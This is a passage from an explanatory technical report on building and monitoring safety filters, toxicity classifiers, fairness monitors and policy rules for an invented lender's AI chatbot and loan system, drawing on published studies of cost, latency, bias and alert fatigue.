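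Neither test closely matches the lender's problem. Waibl and colleagues excluded hate speech from their set of replies, and only 59 of the harmful replies in Ovalle and colleagues' test concerned hate and harassment. Iris Content Guard caught 56 of those 59, and the next best model caught 48. A few hundred of the lender's replies, labelled under its own definition of toxic, would be a more useful test for choosing a filter.

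### What filtering costs

At Waibl and colleagues' prices, checking 100,000 replies one at a time would cost about $9 with Qwen3Guard and $95 with GPT-5.2, a general model. Both sums are small next to the $2,000 that 999 wrong blocks would cost the lender. The delay matters more. Qwen3Guard took 0.13 seconds per reply and GPT-5.2 took 1.12. Models that write out their reasoning can be even slower. In Ovalle and colleagues' test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per item, which would take more than 17 seconds at 100 tokens a second. By contrast, *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports an average of 58 milliseconds for a model that classifies text under a supplied policy, or 240 milliseconds if it must first find the right policy.

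Anthropic has published figures from live traffic for classifiers that screen conversations with its Claude models for dangerous content, such as help with making weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version required 23.7% more computing and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The new version requires about 1% more computing, and in a month of use it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. A filter with the first error rate would wrongly block about 380 of the lender's 99,900 harmless replies, and one with the second would block about 50. With 90% recall, their precision would be 19% and 64%, respectively. Toxic language is less clearly defined than help with making weapons, so a toxicity filter may not reach such low error rates.

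Most of the compute saving comes from checking in two stages. A classifier that uses very little compute screens every exchange and passes only those it flags to a more accurate classifier that uses more. Suppose the first stage uses 1% as much compute as generating a reply and flags 2% of replies, and the second stage uses 50% as much. The average is 1% + 0.02 × 50%, or 2%, compared with 50% if the second stage checked everything. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying customers, because the second stage clears most of them. But the second stage never receives the toxic replies that the first misses. If the first stage catches 98% of toxic replies and the second catches 92% of those it receives, the overall recall is 90%.

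Anthropic's first stage needs little extra computation because it uses numbers that Claude has already calculated while writing. A lender that rents its language model can't access these numbers, but it could put a small classifier in front of a guard model that applies the lender's written policy. OpenAI similarly uses smaller classifiers to decide which content its slower internal model should assess.

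### Checking a reply while the model is writing it

Like the filter for personal data, a toxicity filter can check the whole reply or each chunk as it arrives. It can also check after every token.

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a guard model that checks sentence-sized chunks, and they estimated the delay by replaying stored replies. The average reply had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds.

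| Method | Delay added to the complete reply |
|---|---|
| One check at the end | 36 ms |
| Pausing the model after each chunk to check it | 576 ms |
| Checking each chunk while the model writes the next | 36 ms |

The last figure holds for models that write up to 160 tokens a second. At 320, the checks can't quite keep up and the delay rises to about 100 milliseconds. The main benefit of the third method is that text appears sooner. At 50 tokens a second, the customer would see the first words after about a quarter of a second, rather than more than three seconds when the check comes at the end.

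More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each of 16 checks had an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless reply, 7.7% of harmless replies would be flagged at some point. Guard models built for complete text can have much higher false alarm rates, because an unfinished reply may look more dangerous than the whole. On Yu and colleagues' own test set, which includes the models' written reasoning, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 59% of harmless replies at some point and Llama Guard 4 flagged 27%. A version of Qwen3Guard designed for streaming flagged 13%.

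On average over five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences, with a false positive rate of 7.4%. Results varied considerably between sets. On one public set, it wrongly flagged 15.2% of harmless replies, more than Llama Guard 4 did.

In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that checks a reply after every token and is trained to predict how harmful the rest will be. To create training data, they took the beginning of a reply, had four language models each write four continuations, and averaged a judge's harm scores for the 16 results. If 12 continuations of "Frankly, people like you" were insulting and scored 1, and the other four scored 0, the target score would be 0.75. The drawback is that the filter may stop a harmless reply, such as one that would have continued "deserve a clearer answer than we gave".

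Each decision took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds, depending on the guard model. To reduce false alarms, the system stopped a reply only after two unsafe predictions in a row. Of 813 harmful replies, the largest version stopped 92.6% by the end of the first harmful passage, usually a single sentence, and missed 4.9% altogether. This standard is lenient for a lender, because a customer might read most of an insult before the reply stops.

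Checking early reduces accuracy somewhat. Over six sets of replies, this model's F1 averaged 81.9%, compared with 83.6% for the version of Qwen3Guard that waits for the complete text. The invented lender can already hold each short reply until it is complete to check for personal data, so it can check for toxic language then too.

### Perspective API and the moving threshold

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 after working with Wikimedia on abusive comments. The service was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and researchers adopted it as a standard measure of toxicity.

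Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers tested it or compared it with other systems in 83 of them, used it to measure online discussion in 50, to filter training data for language models in 29, and to evaluate language models' output in 61. The other 18 were critiques. Some developers thus removed text that Perspective flagged from their training data, and researchers then used Perspective to grade the resulting models. An error in its scores could affect both steps, and researchers could not detect it from the grades.

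The scores also changed without warning. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain its model, since slurs and slang change, but it gave users no version numbers to pin and no full list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues, who used a later version of Perspective to rescore a well-known collection of prompts. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a public benchmark, although the prompts and the models were the same.

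A lender that blocks every reply with a toxicity score above 0.7 would have the same problem. If its supplier retrains the classifier and the number of blocks halves overnight, the lender can't tell from the block count whether the filter now raises fewer false alarms or misses more insults. The threshold in the written rule is still 0.7, and a policy engine would log the same policy version before and after the retraining.

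The lender can detect such a change by keeping a fixed set of its own labelled replies and rescoring it every night. Suppose the set has 5,000 harmless replies and 300 toxic ones. Before the update, the filter flags 50 of the harmless replies and 270 of the toxic ones. Afterwards, it flags 25 and 225. The false positive rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%, but recall has fallen from 90% to 75%. The lender can then lower the threshold until the filter again flags 50 harmless replies. If recall returns to 90%, only the scale of the scores has changed. If recall stays lower, the new version is worse for this lender.

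Pinning a version avoids unexpected model changes, but some services don't allow it. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI's moderation service uses a single name for its latest model, so the model behind that name may change. A lender that downloads a guard model can keep the same file indefinitely. If the model takes a written policy, however, editing one sentence of it can shift the scores as much as retraining would, so the policy needs a version number and tests too.

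Hartmann and colleagues also mention that Perspective had an undocumented limit and scored only the first 501 characters of each text. A 150-token reply has about 600 characters, so an insult in its last sentence could have gone unscored. They acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published more about it than its competitors did about theirs. To help researchers compare future tools with Perspective, they have released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Perspective API's closing notice suggests that users look at other tools inspired by it, but a lender that switches will have to choose its threshold again, because a score of 0.7 can mean different things on different classifiers.

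### Whose replies get blocked?

Early toxicity classifiers made more mistakes about some groups than others. In 2018 Jigsaw's own researchers reported that Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, probably because words like "gay" often appeared in abusive comments in its training data. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) summarises other early work in which classifiers often mistook African American English for hate speech. Scores also varied by language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 example in which Perspective gave an English insult a score of 0.97 and the same insult in Hindi a score of 0.10. *Toxic Bias*, by contrast, found that German text got significantly higher scores than text in other languages.

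Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that one toxicity model had a higher false positive rate on African American English than on standard American English at every threshold except the extremes, where a filter flags everything or nothing.

Newer models still have the problem, but to very different degrees. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four large language models as hate speech classifiers, using hateful sentences in which only the name of the targeted group changed. The verdict depended on the group in 10.5% of sentences for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless text) of at least 95% on the standard version of the test, so a buyer comparing only overall accuracy would have missed the difference.

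Dialect still affects filters too. *Not Safe for All* (2026) audited the text filters of image generators by rewriting prompts in several dialects and, for comparison, adding typos that changed the text by a similar amount. The typos barely affected the filters, but some dialects substantially changed the filters' error rates. Indian English had almost no effect in at least one of the comparisons, so the filters were not reacting to all nonstandard text.

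Recent tests of guard models cover languages other than English poorly. Ovalle and colleagues tested only English. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but with general knowledge questions instead of texts to classify. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85% correctly in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba, so it may not apply a policy equally well in both languages.

An unequal filter gives some of the lender's customers the stock reply more often than others. A gay couple might ask about a joint loan and get no answer because the filter blocked a draft that repeated their description of themselves. The lender's gap monitor counts only loan decisions, so it would not detect this. The lender can test for it by writing a few hundred harmless replies, changing only the group or dialect in each one, and counting how often the verdict changes. If the filter uses a written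 policy, the lender can add an exception for neutral mentions of a group. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* also takes this approach. The lender should rerun the toxic examples after each new exception, because an insult can also contain a neutral mention.

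## How the checks affect one another in operation

Each of the lender's checks can pass its own tests and still interfere with another. The clearest example is the rate cap, which can push the approval gap over its limit even when the model and the code are working correctly.

### How the cap opens a 12-point gap

Suppose the lender applies its 5-point limit to age groups as well as to women and men. It receives applications from 500 people under 25 and 500 older people with the same spread of default risk, and the pricing model approves 300 in each group, or 60%. Of the 300 young applicants, 60 have a default risk above 16.7%, the highest at which an 18% loan breaks even. Once the cap applies, the lender declines those 60, so approval among the young falls to 240 of 500, or 48%. The 12-point gap sets off the monitor. In groups of this size, such a gap would hardly ever arise by chance.

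Retraining an accurate model would not close the gap, because the model already approves 60% of both groups. A fairness shield that ran before the cap would have nothing to correct, while one that ran after it would have to change 35 decisions to reduce the gap to 5 points.

The lender could make those changes by approving young applicants it had declined or by refusing older ones it had approved. Suppose the risks of the 60 declined applicants are spread evenly between 16.7% and 20%. Approving the safest 35 would mean making 35 loans below break-even, with a total expected loss of about $1,600 on $6,000 loans. Refusing 35 older applicants would cost far less, because the lender earns only about $7 on each of its riskiest older borrowers, who pay about 21.4%. The cheapest mix is to approve three young applicants and refuse 32 older ones, which would deny loans to people who qualified and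 hardly benefit the young.

The underlying problem is that the lender wants four things that cannot all be true:

- No borrower under 25 pays more than 18%.
- The lender makes no loan below break-even.
- It refuses no older applicant who qualifies.
- Approval rates differ by no more than 5 points.

The first two conditions limit young approvals to 240, and the third keeps older approvals at 300, so the gap has to be 12 points. To resolve the conflict, the lender must either change the loans or give up one of the conditions. If 35 of the 60 found a guarantor who brought their risk below 16.7%, all four conditions would hold.

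| Choice | Approved under 25 | Approved 25 and over | Gap | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the gap | 240 | 300 | 12 points | 60 young applicants get no loan |
| Subsidise 35 loans | 275 | 300 | 5 points | The lender, about $1,600 |
| Refuse 35 older applicants | 240 | 265 | 5 points | The 35 people refused |
| Raise the cap to 20% | 277 | 300 | 4.6 points | Young borrowers, up to 2 points more interest |
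| Cap every loan at 18% | 240 | 240 | 0 points | 60 older applicants get no loan |

The subsidy's low cost here depends on the assumed risks. At a default risk of 25%, each loan would lose $390. Refusing older applicants is the worst choice, since it helps nobody and treats people worse because of their age.

The lender could also stop the alarm by measuring the gap before the cap applies, when it is zero. That is the right figure for judging the model, but the 60 young people still have no loan, so the lender should report the gap both before and after the cap. If the credit committee decides to accept the gap, it should record that decision and the number of people affected.

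### Masked ages, uneven filters and errors that add up

A privacy filter can hide a gap from the monitor. Suppose half the young applicants come through the lender's own website, which sends their age as a number, and half through a partner, which puts a date of birth in a text field. The filter masks dates in the log, so the monitor has no age for the partner's applicants and leaves them out.

| Young applicants | Approved | Rate | Age in the log |
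|---|---|---|---|
| Own website | 140 of 250 | 56% | Yes |
| Partner | 100 of 250 | 40% | No |
| All | 240 of 500 | 48% | |

If the older group's rate is 60% from both sources, the monitor reports a gap of 4 points instead of 12, and the lender appears to comply. To avoid this, the serving layer can add each decision to the group totals before masking the record. The monitor should also report how many applicants it could not place in a group, and raise an alarm when that number jumps.

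Toxicity filters make more mistakes about some groups than others, so they need their own disparity threshold. The 5-point limit for loans is too loose, because it would pass a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless replies to one group and 3% to another. A limit on the ratio between the two rates would catch this. The lender would need about 1,000 labelled harmless replies for each group, which would give roughly 10 wrong blocks for one group and 30 for the other. A sample of that size would be too small to reliably distinguish 1% from 1.5%.

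Wrong blocks also accumulate across filters. Suppose the lender runs five, for personal data, toxic language, hostile prompts, leaked passwords and unauthorised financial advice, and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless replies. If their errors are independent, the share of harmless replies that at least one filter blocks is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

If five filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless replies, and their mistakes are independent, together they block about 4,900 of the lender's 99,900 harmless replies. At that rate, a customer who has a conversation with six replies has a 26% chance of at least one wrong block. The combined error rate would be lower if the filters tended to make mistakes on the same replies, and could be as low as 1% if they always did. The lender can measure this overlap by running all five filters on the same sample.

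To keep the total at 1%, each of the five filters could wrongly block only about 0.2%, which would lower its recall. When several filters look for the same kind of harm, the lender can instead require at least two to agree before blocking. With five independent filters that each wrongly flag 1%, that would cut wrong blocks to about 0.1%. This doesn't work for filters with different tasks, because a leaked password may set off only the password filter.

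### Finding conflicts before launch

A fixed priority among verdicts, such as "deny overrides allow", resolves only conflicts over a single application. The cap and the gap limit never produce conflicting verdicts on the same application, so this kind of rule can't expose the conflict between them. The committee needs a second ranking that states which policy takes precedence when the totals conflict. It will find little guidance elsewhere, since Nirujan and colleagues report limited agreement among governance frameworks about how to rank conflicting principles.

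Joint tests send a whole application through every check and compare the final result with the expected one. To write a test for a 22-year-old with a 20% default risk, for example, a programmer has to ask the committee whether the applicant should get a subsidised loan or a refusal, and may discover that nobody has decided. The tests should also cover failures. When the policy engine is down, the lender's fallback caps every offer at 18%, and the break-even rule would then decline risky older applicants too.

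Replaying past applications shows the effects on groups, which individual tests cannot. The lender runs the same 1,000 applications with different rules switched on.

| Rules switched on | Approved under 25 | Approved 25 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 60% |
| Rate cap only | 60% | 60% |
| Break-even rule only | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 48% | 60% |

Neither rule causes a gap alone, so two teams that each tested only their own rule would find nothing wrong. Five rules can be switched on or off in 32 combinations. At 2 milliseconds a decision, replaying 4,000 applications through all of them would take about four minutes.

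Once the checks are live, the log should list every check that changed an outcome, in order. If it listed only the last one, the 60 refusals would appear to come from the break-even rule alone. The full record would show that the cap lowered the rate and the break-even rule then declined the loan at that rate.

Few organisations seem able to trace outcomes this way. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Only two groups had diagrams that traced data through their systems. A financial technology team spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in a data source. The team recorded each configuration's version, but "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it"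 with the alerts.

A monitor on predictions alone would miss the 12-point gap, because the model's approvals never change. Six of the seven groups tracked their models' predictions, and four tracked the actions taken after business rules had been applied. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) quotes a practitioner with a better alert, which fires when "fewer claims are being auto-approved".

### How common are these checks in practice?

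Published evidence suggests that people have designed far more of these controls than they have tested in use. The 44 studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed fit this pattern, though their selection is somewhat uncertain because the two reviewers often disagreed about which studies qualified. Before they settled their differences by discussion, their agreement was 0.43 for titles and abstracts and 0.28 for full texts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

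*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a larger review, supports the same conclusion. It examined 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Among these, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine reported tests in live production. Most of the 45 were material such as vendors' websites, where a formal evaluation would be unusual. No source covered the whole system, from incoming data to the business decision. For the lender, this gap is more troubling than the lack of testing, because conflicts between checks tend to arise where one part of the system hands over to the next.

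Evidence on fairness monitoring is weaker still. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, studied the 85 open-source projects that Nirujan and colleagues cite. Of 5,733 calls to responsible AI libraries, 118 concerned fairness, and these came from 14 projects. In a sample of 340 logging statements, 73% recorded no metric, and none of the categories the researchers identified was for fairness. They chose projects that showed some interest in responsible AI, so ordinary projects may well log less.

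The standard tools may be partly to blame. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* notes that a well-known checklist for production systems has seven monitoring tests, none of them for fairness, and that the popular fairness toolkits AIF360 and Fairlearn assess a model at a single point in time. Commercial monitoring products do exist, such as Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, which recalculates bias measures on a schedule and sends an alert when the confidence interval falls outside an allowed range.

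Nirujan and colleagues also cite a study of 53,925 repositories as evidence that developers rarely adopt monitoring tools. The conclusion is fair, but the number is misleading because the study analysed far fewer projects. Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues (2026), in *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?*, started with 53,925 projects that listed one of eight tools as a dependency. They removed tutorials, little-known projects and code in other languages, then analysed the 969 remaining projects that used a tool. Evidently AI, which checks data and models for drift, appeared in 23 of them, and Deepchecks, a similar tool, appeared in five. Far more projects used tools for tracking training experiments.

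Policy as code is well established, but mainly for purposes other than serving AI models. Opdebeeck, Alfadel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Policy as Code Adoption, Purpose, and Maintenance*, collected 10,560 policy files from 499 open-source repositories. About 77% of the policies they could classify governed cloud services, virtual machines and containers, or security. None of their 12 categories covered AI models. Of the 70 repositories they examined more closely, only 20% enforced policies in response to events in a running system, as the lender's rate cap does. Foalem, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects*, classed about 1% of 399 repositories as machine learning operations.

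Banks seldom publish their code, so public code is poor evidence of what they do. These studies can show that lenders have few working open-source examples to copy, but not how many lenders have built their own.

Opdebeeck and colleagues also sampled 363 changes made to policies after launch and found that 21% made a policy stricter and 16% relaxed one. If a lender's rules follow the same pattern, refusals and wrong blocks could rise gradually through small edits that each look reasonable. Running the replay after every change would reveal the increase.

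### Too many alerts and too few owners

A monitor is useful only if somebody acts on its alerts. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, engineers described silencing alerts because so many were false. One estimated that 90% of alerts "aren't immediate". Another engineer's company had built a tool to reduce the noise by tracking which alerts its engineers ignored.

The lender could easily reach the same point. Its weekly gap monitor would raise five or six false alarms a year for one pair of groups. If a real problem arose once a year, most alarms would still be false, and staff might dismiss the 12-point gap as another of them. Responses are slow even when people do act. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, and about 40% said that finding and fixing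 a problem took from three days to more than a week. Some also said that false alarms and the difficulty of setting thresholds added to their workload.

One financial technology team in Leest and colleagues' study reduced false alarms by acting only when several signals changed together, such as a rise in missing values and a shift in the model's predictions. This suits data faults but would miss the 12-point gap, because the model's predictions stay the same when the cap takes effect. The lender should let a large gap in final decisions raise an alert on its own, and use combined signals for smaller or noisier changes.

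Divided ownership of rules is harder to fix with software. A banking practitioner who spoke to Leest and colleagues said their organisation probably had a hundred times as many rules as models. A participant in another group described "rules before us, rules afterwards, rules between us", managed by different teams. When a rule is valid code but makes no business sense, the system behaves normally but the customer gets the wrong result.

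At the invented lender, the credit committee owns the cap, the risk team owns the break-even rule, data scientists own the model and the privacy team owns the log filter. The cap and the break-even rule cause the 12-point gap, but the alert will probably go to the data scientists, who can change neither. They may retrain the model because that is the only fix they can make. The lender can avoid this by making one person responsible for the final approval rates, with a deadline for an answer and the authority to bring the other teams together. That authority has to come from senior management. When Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues asked practitioners whether their logging supported responsible AI, one replied that it did not, "because the top-down commitment is missing".
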